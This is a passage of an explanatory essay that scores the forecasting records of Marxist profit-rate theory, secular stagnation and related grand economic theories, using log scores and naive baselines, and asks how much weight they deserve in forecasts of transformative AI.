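# How grand economic theories have fared at forecasting technological change, and how much weight they deserve in forecasts of transformative AI

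## The four theories and how to score a forecast

Economists since Adam Smith have tried to work out where capitalism is heading in the long run, and many of their answers depend on how new technology affects profits, investment and jobs. Four families of theory recur: that the rate of profit tends to fall, that rich economies settle into lasting stagnation, that growth moves in waves of about fifty years, and that machines will eventually leave people with little work to do. All four have implications for artificial intelligence (AI), but how much weight they deserve in forecasting it depends on how well they have forecast so far. That is hard to check because the theorists rarely gave specific numbers and dates.

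### The theories

The rate of profit is a year's profit divided by the capital tied up in production. Karl Marx argued that profit comes from the labour of living workers, and that mechanisation gives each worker more machinery and materials to work with, so profit shrinks relative to capital. In an example from his chapter *The Law As Such*, wages and profit stay at £100 each while the capital in machinery and materials grows from £50 to £400, and the rate of profit falls from 66⅔% (100/150) to 20% (100/500). On this account, the rate falls because new technology makes labour more productive.

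Secular stagnation ("secular" in the sense of long-term) means lasting weak growth, either because people want to save more than firms want to invest or because innovation has slowed. The American economist Alvin Hansen made the case in a presidential address to the American Economic Association, *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939). By his rough estimate, population growth and newly opened territory had accounted for about half of all new capital in the nineteenth century. With both running out, he argued, only technology could keep investment high enough for full employment, and it would have to advance faster than before. Lawrence Summers revived the idea in November 2013. According to Backhouse and Boianovsky, he suggested that saving at full employment might exceed investment at any interest rate of zero or above. In Robert Gordon's supply-side version, which Allgoewer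 (2016) lists beside Summers's in *History of economic thought*, growth is weak because there is too little innovation.

A long wave, or Kondratiev wave, is a supposed cycle of about fifty years in growth, prices and innovation. It is named after Nikolai Kondratiev, a Soviet economist of the 1920s. Carlota Perez developed an influential modern version, which the magazine strategy+business summarises as two periods of 20 to 30 years each. During "installation", speculative capital pushes a new set of technologies into use. During "deployment", they start to improve life more widely. If that is right, the social gains from a technology arrive decades after the speculative investment in it.

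John Maynard Keynes described both a gloomy and a cheerful form of the end of work in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He warned of "technological unemployment", joblessness that appears when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he thought it a temporary phase on the way to abundance and leisure. Some current research is less reassuring. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes Pascual Restrepo's model of an economy with human-level AI, in which labour's share of income approaches zero even though people keep some economic role.

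A forecaster can't adopt all four theories, because they can conflict. On Marx's account, for instance, an enormous build-out of data centres should depress the rate of profit, while on Hansen's it is the sort of investment outlet that a stagnating economy needs.

### What a theory is for

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) set out the idea in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and also used the agricultural revolution as a comparison. In a later note, Open Philanthropy stressed that this is a far larger change than people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

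Karnofsky admitted that such a definition leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added more detailed tests, any one of which is sufficient. One is AI that can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. Another is AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology of that historic importance. He also allowed for surveillance systems or autonomous weapons that drive a comparable transition. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) instead sets the threshold at productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical rate, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If productivity had been growing at 1% a year, the threshold would be 3% to 5%.

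These tests could be met years apart. AI might be able to do half the world's paid work well before the effect shows up in growth figures. Ben Jones, in the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, expects physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow human adoption to hold innovation back even where intelligence is unlimited. So two people who both say "by 2036" may be forecasting different events.

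There are broadly two ways to forecast such a thing. A trend-based forecast extends a measured series at its past rate, with an error range taken from its past errors. A theory-driven forecast is deduced from a claim about how the economy works, and may contradict the current trend. Hansen's forecast was theory-driven. Output per person had risen by about 1.5% a year in western Europe and the United States up to the First World War, but he argued that the conditions behind full employment had gone.

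A theory is useful when no series tracks the outcome being forecast. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, considers extending a long-running trend one of the better ways to forecast, and gives the growth of world population to 10 billion as an easy case. But he notes that AI has no comparable series, such as an annual index of how transformative it has become. He compares the problem to a pan of water that has warmed from 70°F to 150°F without bubbling. The thermometer readings allow a decent guess at when the water will reach 212°F, but you need a theory of boiling to know that anything will happen then.

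The main attraction of theory is that only a forecaster who has one can predict a turning point before the data show it. Theory can also lead forecasters to predict turning points that never come, and judging whether it helps them on balance requires evidence from many fields.

### The scoring procedure

Scoring a forecast starts with the original text and its date, both of which can be hard to establish. Keynes first gave his essay as a talk in 1928, expanded it into a lecture in June 1930, and published it that October, during a slump that had not begun when he gave the talk. October 1930 is the sensible date because the wording became fixed then. Marx's *Capital Volume Three* is harder to date. Marx wrote the material between 1863 and 1883, and Friedrich Engels finished editing it only in 1894, eleven years after Marx's death. A fall in profits during the 1880s would count as something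 Marx forecast if the text is dated to his drafts, but as history if it is dated to 1894.

Going back to the text also corrects the version that people remember. Keynes wrote that a fifteen-hour week "may put off the problem for a great while", in a passage about sharing out whatever work remains. This is weaker than the prediction of a fifteen-hour week he is famous for, but it is still a claim about how much work there would be.

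The scorer then separates the theorist's claims about direction, timing, size and mechanism, because a forecast can be right about one and wrong about another. In Hansen's address, the direction is toward weak recoveries and a hard core of unemployment, and the mechanism is a shortage of investment outlets as population growth slows and the frontier closes. He put the size of the loss at perhaps half or more of the old outlets, but he set no deadline for his central claim. If American growth had collapsed after 1945 because of an unrelated banking disaster, Hansen would have been right about the direction but deserved very little credit.

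The scorer next chooses a variable and a deadline that would settle each claim. Vague theories often contain quite precise claims. Hansen expected foreign investment to play an incomparably smaller role over the next fifty years than it had in the nineteenth century, so that claim could be checked around 1989. He also relied on forecasts that the United States would add only about a third as many people in the 1940s as in the 1920s, or roughly 5 million instead of 16 million, which could be checked against the 1950 census. Other variables can be measured in more than one way. An analyst can compute the rate of profit before or after tax, and can value machinery at its original or replacement cost. The scorer should choose before looking at the results, or at least report what the other choices would have given.

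A forecast should also be compared with a naive baseline, which is the forecast anyone could make without the theory, usually "no change" or "the same growth rate". Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which implies growth of between 1.4% and 2.1% a year. Hansen's figure for past growth in output per person, 1.5% a year, multiplies income about 4.4 times over a century. Extrapolating that rate, with no theory of capitalism, would therefore have given a forecast near the bottom of Keynes's range. Keynes still deserves credit for predicting continued growth when, as he complained, it was common to hear that rapid improvement was over, but his theory deserves much less.

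The last step is to count the misses along with the hits. The safest way is to list every claim in a text, whether or not anyone still quotes it, before checking any of them. For Keynes's essay, the list would also include his suggestion that within his own lifetime people might perform all the operations of agriculture, mining and manufacturing with a quarter of the usual human effort, and his prediction that events would prove both the revolutionaries and the reactionaries of his day wrong.

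Selection affects whole theories too. Backhouse and Boianovsky found that secular stagnation had largely dropped out of economic discussion by 2013, when Summers revived it to explain the weak recovery from the financial crisis. Economists tend to rediscover a theory when events have started to resemble it, so anyone who scores the theory only from its revival will see it at its best and miss the decades in which it looked wrong.

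### The log score

When a forecaster gives a probability, we can compare it with the baseline using the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and the naive baseline gives it 40%. If the event happens, the forecaster's score is higher than the baseline's by ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.56. If it doesn't, the relevant probabilities are 30% and 60%, and the forecaster's score is lower by 0.69, since ln(0.3/0.6) = −0.69.

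The loss is bigger than the gain, so someone who keeps forecasting at these odds must be right more than about 55% of the time to gain on average. Exaggerating lowers the average score. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% gains 0.18 on average, while one who says 95% loses 0.14, because each failure now subtracts 2.48. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. A forecast that matches the baseline scores zero, since ln(1) = 0, which is another form of the Keynes problem.

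A single result is weak evidence of skill, and average scores become informative only over many forecasts. This makes it hard to score theories whose predictions can't be checked for fifty or a hundred years.

The wording of a probability also matters. In 2016 Karnofsky estimated the chance of transformative AI within twenty years as "at least 10%". That forecast is far more specific than what most grand theorists have offered, and it has a deadline, but "at least 10%" covers both 10% and 60%, which would earn very different scores. His later estimates of about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100 are easier to score.

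### Where scoring goes wrong

Some claims have no date. Marx wrote in *Counteracting Influences* that the effects of his law of the falling rate of profit become pronounced "only under certain circumstances and only after long periods". A rate of profit that rises for thirty years doesn't contradict this, and it isn't clear that a sixty-year rise would.

A second difficulty in the same chapter is that Marx named six forces that work against the fall: harder-driven labour, wages pushed below their normal level, cheaper machinery and materials, a pool of unemployed workers, foreign trade, and share capital that earns only a low return. Including them is sensible economics and improves the theory. Cheaper machinery is a particularly good point, since the productivity growth that gives each worker more equipment also lowers the equipment's price. In the worked example, profit on £500 of capital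 would have to be about £333, not £100, to hold the rate at 66⅔%. But unless the theorist estimates beforehand how strong the opposing forces will be, no outcome can count against the law, because a fall in the rate confirms it and any rise can be attributed to those forces.

Conditions stated in advance are more respectable than excuses made afterwards, but they can also protect a forecast from being judged wrong. Keynes expected the economic problem to be solved, or nearly so, within a century, "assuming no important wars and no important increase in population". The Second World War and the growth of world population violated those conditions, so strictly speaking that forecast is void. He attached no such conditions to his forecast that living standards would rise four to eightfold, so it can still be scored.

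Researchers should revise their theories, but a revised theory should be scored only on what happens after the revision. *From long waves to great surges* (Perez, 2015) proposed replacing "Kondratiev long waves" with "great surges" and re-examined the historical record in that light. The 2015 version can earn no forecasting credit for fitting events that were already known, and the earlier version keeps any misses it had. The same applies to secular stagnation as Summers restated it in 2013.

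Most of the theorists behind these four families gave no probabilities, so nobody can compute a true log score for them. Each claim must instead be judged a hit, a partial, a miss or unscorable. A claim is a hit if the stated outcome arrived by the deadline and at about the stated size. It is a partial if the direction was right but the timing, size or mechanism was wrong, and a miss if the outcome failed to arrive or the opposite happened. It is unscorable if it has no usable variable or deadline, or if its stated conditions were not met. Reasonable people will disagree about some partials. The baseline needs its own verdict on the same claim, because a hit that "no change" would also have scored is no evidence for the theory. An unscorable claim may still be true, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide how far to trust the next one.

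## The falling rate of profit

Marx gave no date for the fall in the rate of profit and no figure for its size, but he did give a formula. He divided capital into constant capital (c), which is the value of machinery and materials, and variable capital (v), which is the money spent on wages. Surplus value (s) is the value that workers create beyond their own wages, and he held that all profit comes from it. The rate of profit is then

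r = s/(c + v) = (s/v)/(c/v + 1)

where dividing the top and bottom by v gives the longer form. So the rate depends on only two ratios: s/v, which is how much profit each pound of wages brings in, and c/v, which is how much machinery and material stands behind each pound of wages. Marx's table in *Capital Vol. III* holds s/v at 1. As c/v rises from 1 to 4, the rate of profit falls from 50% to 20%. To get back to 50% with c/v still at 4, s/v would have to reach 2.5, so that £100 of wages yielded £250 of profit.

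Employers can't raise profits this way indefinitely. The hundred workers in Marx's table create £200 of value a week. If they use £400 of machinery and materials, the rate of profit can't exceed 50% (200/400) even when wages are zero, and with £800 it can't exceed 25%. In *Capital Vol. III Part III*, Marx compared two labourers working twelve hours a day with 24 labourers who each do two hours of surplus work. Even if the two "could live on air" and needed no wages, they could do only 24 hours of surplus work a day, compared with the larger group's 48. He concluded that getting more surplus work from each of fewer workers can slow the fall in the rate of profit but not prevent it.

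That conclusion holds only if the value of machinery per worker keeps rising. Of Marx's six counteracting forces, making workers work harder and paying them less raise s/v, but cheaper machinery matters most here because it lowers c/v. If equipment gets cheaper as fast as firms add it, c/v doesn't rise and the ceiling never forces the profit rate down. Marx thought the value of machinery would usually grow, though more slowly than its quantity. He allowed that its value might stay flat or fall, but only "in isolated cases", and he didn't prove that such cases would stay isolated.

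The two ratios make the theory somewhat easier to test. An analyst who finds a falling rate of profit can check whether c/v rose, as Marx expected, or s/v fell, which would suggest a different explanation. Total profits don't test the theory, because they can rise while the rate of profit falls. In another of Marx's examples, profit rises by half, from £2 million to £3 million, but the rate of profit halves because capital triples, from £6 million to £18 million.

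### Would firms install the machines?

The most influential objection came from the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio. In 1961 he proved that if firms adopt only techniques that cut their costs at current prices and wages, and the real wage then stays the same, the general rate of profit must rise.

An economy with a single good, which people both consume and use up in making more of it, is enough to show why. Making one unit takes a units of the good and l hours of labour, at a wage of b units an hour. The cost is a + bl, so the rate of profit is (1 − a − bl)/(a + bl). Suppose firms can choose between an old technique (a = 0.5, l = 1) and a more mechanised one (a = 0.6, l = 0.5):

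| Technique | Hourly wage | Cost per unit | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.30 | 0.80 | 25% |
| Mechanised | 0.30 | 0.75 | 33% |
| Mechanised | 0.40 | 0.80 | 25% |
| Mechanised | 0.48 | 0.84 | 19% |
| Old | 0.48 | 0.98 | 2% |

At the original wage, mechanisation raises the rate of profit from 25% to 33%. This is almost obvious with one good, because the rate then depends only on cost. Okishio proved that the rate also rises in an economy of many industries, where a new technique in one changes prices in all the others.

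The usual Marxist reply is that wages don't stay constant. Under the old technique an hour of labour produces 0.5 units, net of the inputs used up, and the worker gets 0.3, or 60%. Under the mechanised one it produces 0.8. If workers keep their 60%, the wage rises to 0.48 and the rate of profit falls to 19%. In Marx's terms, s/v has stayed at two-thirds while c/v has risen from 1.67 to 2.5. In this example, the rate of profit falls if the wage rises above 0.4. Basu (2024), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Profit in Classical-Marxian Models*, explains that Marx and Okishio can both be right, because Okishio held the real wage constant and Marx held the workers' share constant. *Marx after Okishio* (2022) extends the result to many goods and gives conditions under which a cost-cutting technique lowers the rate of profit even though the rate of exploitation stays the same.

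This makes the argument logically consistent, but the fall in profit then comes from the wage rise rather than the machines. In the last row of the table, firms that had kept the old technique would earn only 2%. Marx called it absurd to explain a falling rate of profit by rising wages, except in unusual cases. He could answer that s/v hasn't changed here, but the real wage has still gone up by 60%. According to *Technical change, income distribution, profitability*, the philosopher Philippe van Parijs argued in 1980 that dropping the fixed wage doesn't help build a theory of falling profits.

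The forecast also depends on how strong workers are. Basu models three kinds of economy. Where labour is strong enough to hold its share of income, new techniques can lower the rate of profit whatever employers expect. Where labour is weak, or where there is a large reserve of rural workers, the rate can fall only if employers chose their techniques expecting real wages to drop. Basu considers the weak-labour case particularly relevant since the early 1980s, when the wage share began to decline in many countries, and notes that the downward trend in the American rate of profit reversed at about the same time. On this version of the theory, a forecaster in 2026 has less reason to expect a falling rate of profit than one in 1970 had.

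Other Marxists reject Okishio's set-up. *The transformation from value determination to value realization* argues that he merged the production of surplus value with its realisation (the sale of the goods), and so assumed away one of the conflicts that Marx thought drove the fall in the profit rate. *The Dynamics of the Profit Rate in an Extended Okishio Framework* (Liuh, 2025) instead adds machines that last for many years. In its numerical example, the profit rate starts at 38.7%, and one industry discovers a technique that needs 35% less labour but eight times as much machinery. The technique lowers running costs, including wear on the machines, so every firm in the industry adopts it. After prices adjust, the general rate of profit is 30.0%.

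Individually sensible decisions can lower everyone's profits in this way, with no rise in the real wage, but only if firms look solely at running costs and ignore what their money could earn elsewhere. On Liuh's figures, the extra capital would bring in only about 10% a year at the old prices, when capital in general was earning almost 39%. A firm that noticed this wouldn't buy the machines. Liuh accepts that the result comes from the definition of cost and that earlier proofs hold under their own definition. *Technical change and falling profitability* (2025), in *Capital & Class*, still defends Marx's law against attempts to refute it.

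### Mandel's limit to automation

This literature contains three forecasts: that the general rate of profit falls in the long run, that crises keep recurring, and that capitalism can't survive full automation. Marx linked the first two by describing crises as "momentary and forcible solutions" that destroy the value of existing capital and so let the rate of profit recover for a while.

The third, from the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel, is the most relevant to AI. In *Late Capitalism*, Mandel (1972) argued that if only living labour creates surplus value, removing labour from production removes profit too. In a passage quoted in Morris-Suzuki's *Robots and Capitalism*, he called this the "absolute inner limit" of capitalism and concluded that automation could not spread to all production while capitalism lasted. Morris-Suzuki infers that, before this limit is reached, more automation must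 mean either harsher exploitation of the remaining workers or lower average profits, because an automated firm can profit only by absorbing surplus value created elsewhere.

Whether the limit exists depends on the labour theory of value. In the one-good economy above, a technique that used no labour (l = 0) and 0.7 units of input would still earn a profit of (1 − 0.7)/0.7, or 43%. There is no limit here if profit is measured as a physical surplus, but if value consists of labour time, the surplus has no value. Mandel also argued that robots don't buy goods, a point that doesn't depend on the labour theory. This raises a serious worry about who would have the income to keep production going, but it isn't a proof of impossibility, since owners, governments and other firms also buy things.

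Mandel (1985), in *Marx, the Present Crisis and the Future of Labour*, was more specific about the near future. He thought that under capitalism the depression that had begun around 1970 would most likely continue for a long time, with partial automation and only "marginal robotisation". He expected wage-earners to make up 80% to 90% of the active population in the West, Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union until the end of the century. He also thought computers could not compete with the 15 trillion connections in a human brain "in any foreseeable future".

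Wage labour did remain the norm in the West, but a forecast of "no change" would also have been right about that. The forecast of a long depression is more doubtful, because Marxist estimates show the world rate of profit already rising from 1982. "Marginal" and "foreseeable" are too vague to score, but anyone who ignored machine intelligence for the rest of their career because of the remark about brains would have been badly misled.

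Mandel's central claim, that full automation is impossible under capitalism, remains untested because no economy has come near full automation. As a probability, the claim is a forecast of 0%, and a single counterexample would give it a log score of minus infinity. A more cautious follower could read it as saying that capitalism will end if full automation comes. That would make it a forecast about institutions, with no bearing on whether or when the technology will arrive.

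### Roberts's slumps

Most Marxist economists have avoided dates, but Michael Roberts, an economist in the City of London and a blogger, has given them. In *Forecast for 2018* (2017), he proposed that slumps come every 8 to 10 years, driven by a longer cycle in profitability. In the United States, profitability rises for 16 to 18 years in this cycle and then falls for about as long. He added a short cycle of four to six years and a long wave of 54 to 72 years. In his scheme, a depression occurs when the downward phases coincide. He dated the start of the latest depression to 2008 and expected it to reach its bottom, along with another slump, around 2018.

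Roberts had also forecast, at the end of 2016, that growth would not pick up in 2017 and that a sharp downturn in the major economies was probable by the second half of that year. Instead, almost all of them grew faster. Roberts said that he had been wrong and that the major economies would probably escape a slump in 2018 as well. But he saw no need to revise the fundamentals of his theory, because profits had recovered since mid-2016 and investment had followed, as the theory implies.

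That defence is partly fair, because investment may well follow profits within a year or so. But this rule only helps someone who can forecast profits, and Roberts couldn't. If slumps come about every nine years, a forecaster with no theory would give one an 11% chance in any given year. No slump came in 2017, so if Roberts's "probably" meant 60%, his log score for that year was 0.80 below that baseline, since ln(0.40/0.89) = −0.80.

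Many others made similar predictions. The Fiscal Times' *Worried About a Recession?* (2015) reported a Bloomberg survey in which 11 of 31 economists expected the next American recession in 2018, and all but two expected one within five years. Calculated Risk's blog post *Predicting the Next Recession* (2018) describes how the blog correctly rejected the recession calls of late 2015, and notes that forecasters have a terrible record of predicting recessions.

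A slump came in 2020, within the Bloomberg economists' five-year window and two years after Roberts's date. Roberts has since attributed it to falling profitability in the productive part of the American economy. But the pandemic would have closed businesses in 2020 regardless of the trend in profits, so neither his theory nor the economists deserve much credit for the forecast.

### Has the world rate of profit fallen?

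Most attempts to measure a world rate of profit are recent. Roberts describes his own estimates, those of Deepankar Basu and colleagues, and a newer study by Pooyah Karambakhsh of Sydney University. In *Was Marx right?*, Rotta and Kumar (2023) built a separate dataset from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

| Estimate | Coverage | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
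| Roberts | 19 large economies | 1950–2019 | Long-run fall, with a partial recovery from 1982 to 1997 |
| Basu and colleagues | 25 countries | 1960–2019 | Downward trend |
| Rotta and Kumar | 43 countries, 56 industries | 2000–2014 | Fall worldwide, both between and within countries |
| Karambakhsh | 32 countries | 1952–2019 | From a peak of 11% in 1966 to 7% in 2019 |

All four show a decline, and the studies that break it into its parts mostly support Marx's mechanism. Rotta and Kumar report that Basu and colleagues found profits taking a growing share of income, but capital growing so much relative to output that the rate of profit fell anyway. Karambakhsh also finds that rising capital intensity was the main cause, but in his figures s/v fell too, between 1965 and 1982 and again after 1997, so workers' gains caused part of the decline. In China the rate fell from over 15% to under 8%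 as the country industrialised.

These four results are weaker evidence than their agreement suggests, partly because they share much of their data. Roberts and Karambakhsh both use the Penn World Table, a standard database for comparing national economies. Basu and colleagues used an extended version of it, along with the industry database that Rotta and Kumar also use. The drop from 11% to 7% starts from the highest point in Karambakhsh's series, after a rise that began in 1952, so a comparison from the first year would show a smaller fall. None of the series covers the half-century after Engels published Marx's text.

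Economists also disagree about what counts as capital. Some include only machinery and buildings, while others add wages and stocks of materials. In Marx's table, leaving wages out of capital would turn a fall from 50% to 20% into one from 100% to 25%. Roberts argues that such choices change the level of the rate but not its direction or turning points. Some analysts deduct wear and tear from the capital stock, while others use the gross figure. *The Capitalist in the 21st Century* (2026), an essay in the socialist magazine Cosmonaut, treats constant capital as roughly a year's depreciation, which gives a ratio of yearly flows rather than a return on what firms have invested.

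Rotta and Kumar go further and argue that nobody can calculate Marx's variables properly from ordinary national accounts, because Marx counted finance, trade and government as unproductive. They assign surplus value only to productive activities. Across the countries they study, the rate of profit on productive capital alone is fairly flat as income per head rises. The rate on all capital is lower in rich countries because more of their capital is unproductive. Rotta and Kumar point out that Marx's original prediction didn't include this second mechanism.

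Conventional figures can suggest the opposite. Roberts reports in *Global profits* that the investor and writer Ruchir Sharma calculates that American corporate earnings rose from 7% of GDP in the late 1990s to 11% recently. The rate of profit equals profit's share of output divided by the ratio of capital to output, so this rise would increase the return on corporate capital unless that capital had grown by at least 57% relative to GDP. Roberts, using a broader Marxian definition, finds that the overall American rate has declined modestly over the same years. Some of the gap probably comes from tax, since Sharma credits tax cuts with part of the increase. A scorer who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore find either a rise or a fall in American profitability since the 1990s.

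### Profits and AI in 2026

Profits have grown faster since 2020. Roberts's average for the United States, Britain, Japan, Germany and China shows corporate profits rising by 7.7% a year in the first half of the 2020s, compared with 3.9% in the 2010s, and growth accelerated further at the end of 2025. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, which accounts for some of the difference. But he finds that the rate of profit in the productive part of the American economy has also risen since the pandemic, and he sees no slump coming in any major economy except Germany.

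Roberts and Sharma disagree about the cause. Sharma attributes more than half of American corporate profits to government deficits. Roberts thinks that gets cause and effect backwards and points to the falling share of income that goes to workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts that share at 52.7% of output in the American nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations was up 18.7% on a year earlier. In Marx's terms, s/v is rising, which is one of the forces he thought counteract the fall in the rate of profit.

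The theory's followers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower the rate of profit. Roberts thinks capitalism may get "a new lease of life", after a slump, if AI lets firms shed labour and extract more surplus value. He says much depends on whether the huge investment in data centres pays off. Mandel's argument implies the opposite, because shedding labour eliminates the source of surplus value. Cosmonaut's essay describes an "inexorable" chain, not specific to AI, in which rising investment lowers profit rates, shrinks the capitalist class and increases state control of investment. An investment boom as large as AI's ought to speed that up.

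These views could be turned into a proper forecast. If AI spending raised the ratio of capital to output by 20%, the share of American business output that doesn't go to labour would have to rise from 47.3% to 56.8% to keep the gross return on capital unchanged, leaving workers with 43.2%. A follower of Marx could put a probability on that happening by, say, 2035. None of these writers does, and Roberts's claim, because of its "if", is compatible with either outcome.

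### The verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Marx: the general rate of profit falls in the long run | Unscorable as written; a partial if 2019 counts as the deadline | "No change" misses, but extending the existing decline does as well as Marx |
| Marx: crises keep recurring | Hit | Hit, since crises were already recurring in his lifetime |
| Roberts: sharp downturn in the second half of 2017 | Miss | Hit |
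| Roberts: slump around 2018 | Miss | Hit |
| Mandel: automation can't become complete under capitalism | Unscorable so far | Also untested |

Marx wrote that economists since Adam Smith had seen profit rates falling but had failed to explain why. The baseline for his main claim is therefore someone in the 1860s who had no theory and expected the decline to continue, and who would also have got the direction right. Marx's theory deserves credit beyond this baseline for the mechanism, because capital intensity did rise and seems to account for much of the fall after 1966.

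The claim that any of this foretold a technological transition is much harder to support. Marx expected firms to keep replacing labour with machinery, and they have, but that was already plain in the factories he was describing. He gave no method for predicting the date or nature of a new technology from the rate of profit. Even perfect knowledge of the rate wouldn't have helped much, because on the Marxist estimates it rose from 1982 to 1997 and fell from 1997 to 2019, and computing advanced rapidly through both periods.

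## Secular stagnation

Most investment in a growing economy serves the growth itself, because new workers need tools and new households need homes. Alvin Hansen called this the "widening" of capital, as opposed to "deepening", in which firms use more capital for each unit of output. In *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth*, he drew on estimates for England and the United States to argue that capital and output had grown at about the same pace for fifty years or more. Nearly all investment had therefore been widening. In that case, net investment takes up a share of output equal to

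I/Y = k × g

where k is the ratio of capital to output and g is the growth rate. If k is 3 (a round number for illustration) and output grows by 4% a year, roughly Hansen's figure for the United States, investment absorbs 12% of output. Without population growth, only the 1.5% growth in output per person remains, and investment absorbs 4.5%.

Saving doesn't fall to match, since people still save for retirement and the rich still save much of what they earn. In principle, a lower interest rate would close the gap by discouraging saving and making more projects worth borrowing for. The neutral interest rate is the real (inflation-adjusted) rate that closes the gap at full employment. It may be negative, but central banks can't push the rates they set much below zero, because people would hold cash instead.

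According to Quartz, Lawrence Summers used the example of a neutral rate of −2% or −3% in his November 2013 speech. With inflation at 2%, a central bank can lower the real rate only to about −2%, which is one point too high if the neutral rate is −3%. With inflation at 1%, the real rate is two points too high. Output and employment then fall until people can no longer afford to save so much. In a 2014 essay for the World Economic Forum, Summers argued that this could keep an economy from full employment indefinitely.

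Technology matters in this theory mainly because it requires investment. Hansen complained that no technology that required as much investment as the railway or the car had emerged in the 1930s. An invention that makes everyone better off but needs few machines does little to solve the problem.

### Hansen and the postwar boom

Hansen attributed about 40% of capital formation in western Europe in the late nineteenth century, and about 60% in the United States, to population growth. Population growth accounted for roughly those shares of the growth in output, and capital had kept pace with output, so he attributed the same shares of investment to it. He called this a first approximation and said he hadn't been able to do the proper study.

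Hansen relied on a forecast that the United States would add 5 million people in the 1940s. It added about 19 million, and another 28 million in the 1950s. He also expected "sick recoveries", but American unemployment averaged under 5% from 1948 to 1969. He set no deadline, but he called inadequate investment the problem of "our generation", which seems to mean thirty years at most.

Others made the same forecast with dates. Paul Samuelson, a former student of Hansen's, warned in 1943 that a sudden peace and a hasty end to the war effort would bring the worst unemployment any economy had faced. In August 1945 the federal Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion said that perhaps 8 million Americans could be out of work by spring 1946, which would have been about 14% of the labour force. The government did demobilise quickly, but unemployment in 1946 averaged about 2.3 million, or 3.9%.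 Households had earned wages during the war with little to buy, and they spent more once it ended.

Hansen did better when he forecast that foreign investment would play a much smaller role over the next fifty years. The economists Maurice Obstfeld and Alan Taylor estimate that foreign assets were worth nearly a fifth of world output before the First World War, about a twentieth in 1945 and about a quarter by 1980. So he was right for roughly three of the five decades. But foreign lending had already collapsed when he gave his address, so a forecast of no change would have been just as accurate.

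### Summers and the neutral rate

By 2013 the economy looked much more like the one Hansen had described. In *NABE*, a 2014 speech to the National Association for Business Economics, Summers estimated that American output was 10% below what forecasters in 2007 had expected it to be by then. The gap between output and what officials thought the economy could produce was half that size, but only because they had lowered their estimates.

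Summers offered six reasons why the neutral rate might have fallen. Firms wanted less debt-financed investment, partly because new technology companies needed little capital. WhatsApp, for example, was worth more than Sony but had required almost no capital. The labour force was growing more slowly. Income had shifted to people and companies that save more of it. Equipment had become cheaper, lower inflation had changed how tax affects interest, and governments abroad were accumulating safe assets. He took no position on whether technological progress had slowed.

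Nobody can observe the neutral rate, so economists at the Federal Reserve estimate it. They compare the actual real rate with the gap between actual and potential output, then estimate the real rate at which that gap would have been zero. Forecasts of interest rates, growth and inflation are easier to score. The official forecasts below come from Federal Reserve officials in December 2013 and, for the Treasury yield, from the Congressional Budget Office in February 2014.

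| Quantity | Official forecast | "No change" from late 2013 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve policy rate, end of 2016 | 1.75% | 0–0.25% | 0.5–0.75% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield, 2019 | 5.0% | about 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Growth during 2015 | 3.0–3.4% | about 2% | about 2% |
| Inflation during 2015 | 1.5–2.0% | about 1% | about 0.4% |

Summers was right, while the official forecasters erred in the same direction every time. They had assumed that the economy would return to its old average, a common assumption in forecasting models. But repeating the latest figures would also have produced better forecasts than theirs, and Summers gave no numbers that would show whether he could do better than that.

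He was less right about jobs. Unemployment fell to 3.5% by late 2019 with the policy rate above zero, so some feasible interest rate was consistent with full employment. One answer is that government borrowing and spending had helped. According to Bruegel's *Secular stagnation and the future of economic stabilisation*, Summers and Łukasz Rachel estimated in 2019 that neutral rates in advanced economies would have fallen further without them.

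In *Reflections on Secular Stagnation*, a 2015 talk, Summers called stagnation the great economic challenge "of the next 20 years", a period that ends in 2035. He repeated the diagnosis in a 2017 interview that he reproduces in *The threat of secular stagnation has not gone away*. In March 2020, he still expected slow growth, low inflation and low interest rates, according to WABE's *Where are interest rates going?*.

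Then American inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, and the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero to over 5% within about sixteen months. Summers changed his mind, and at a debate in March 2023 he suggested that the real neutral rate might now be 1.5% to 2% (BNN Bloomberg, 2023), about four points higher than the figures he had asked people to imagine ten years earlier.

His opponent that day, the former IMF chief economist Olivier Blanchard, thought ageing populations would keep saving more and push rates back down. Even so, Central Banking's *Blanchard and Summers say higher inflation likely to persist* reports that both men expect rates to stay above their pre-pandemic level. Singh, in *Larry Summers isn't worried about secular stagnation anymore*, also argues that the underlying causes of low rates remain. Rates set to fight inflation can't settle the question, because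 they are supposed to be above the neutral rate.

Federal Reserve officials' long-run estimates of the neutral rate have reversed only part of their earlier fall. After subtracting the 2% inflation target, their estimates were about 2% in 2013, 0.5% in 2019 and 1% at the end of 2025. By that measure, Summers's 2023 figure looks somewhat high, and a return to −2% looks a long way off. Real interest rates have drifted downward since the fourteenth century, with large departures from the trend in both directions, so the rates seen in 2013 and 2023 were weak grounds for announcing a new era.

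### Were only the inputs wrong?

In *Secular Stagnation and Monetary Policy* (2016), Summers defends Hansen as "a couple of generations too early". The baby boom supplied the investment outlets that Hansen thought had closed. On this view, Hansen's mechanism was sound, but the population forecasts he relied on were wrong.

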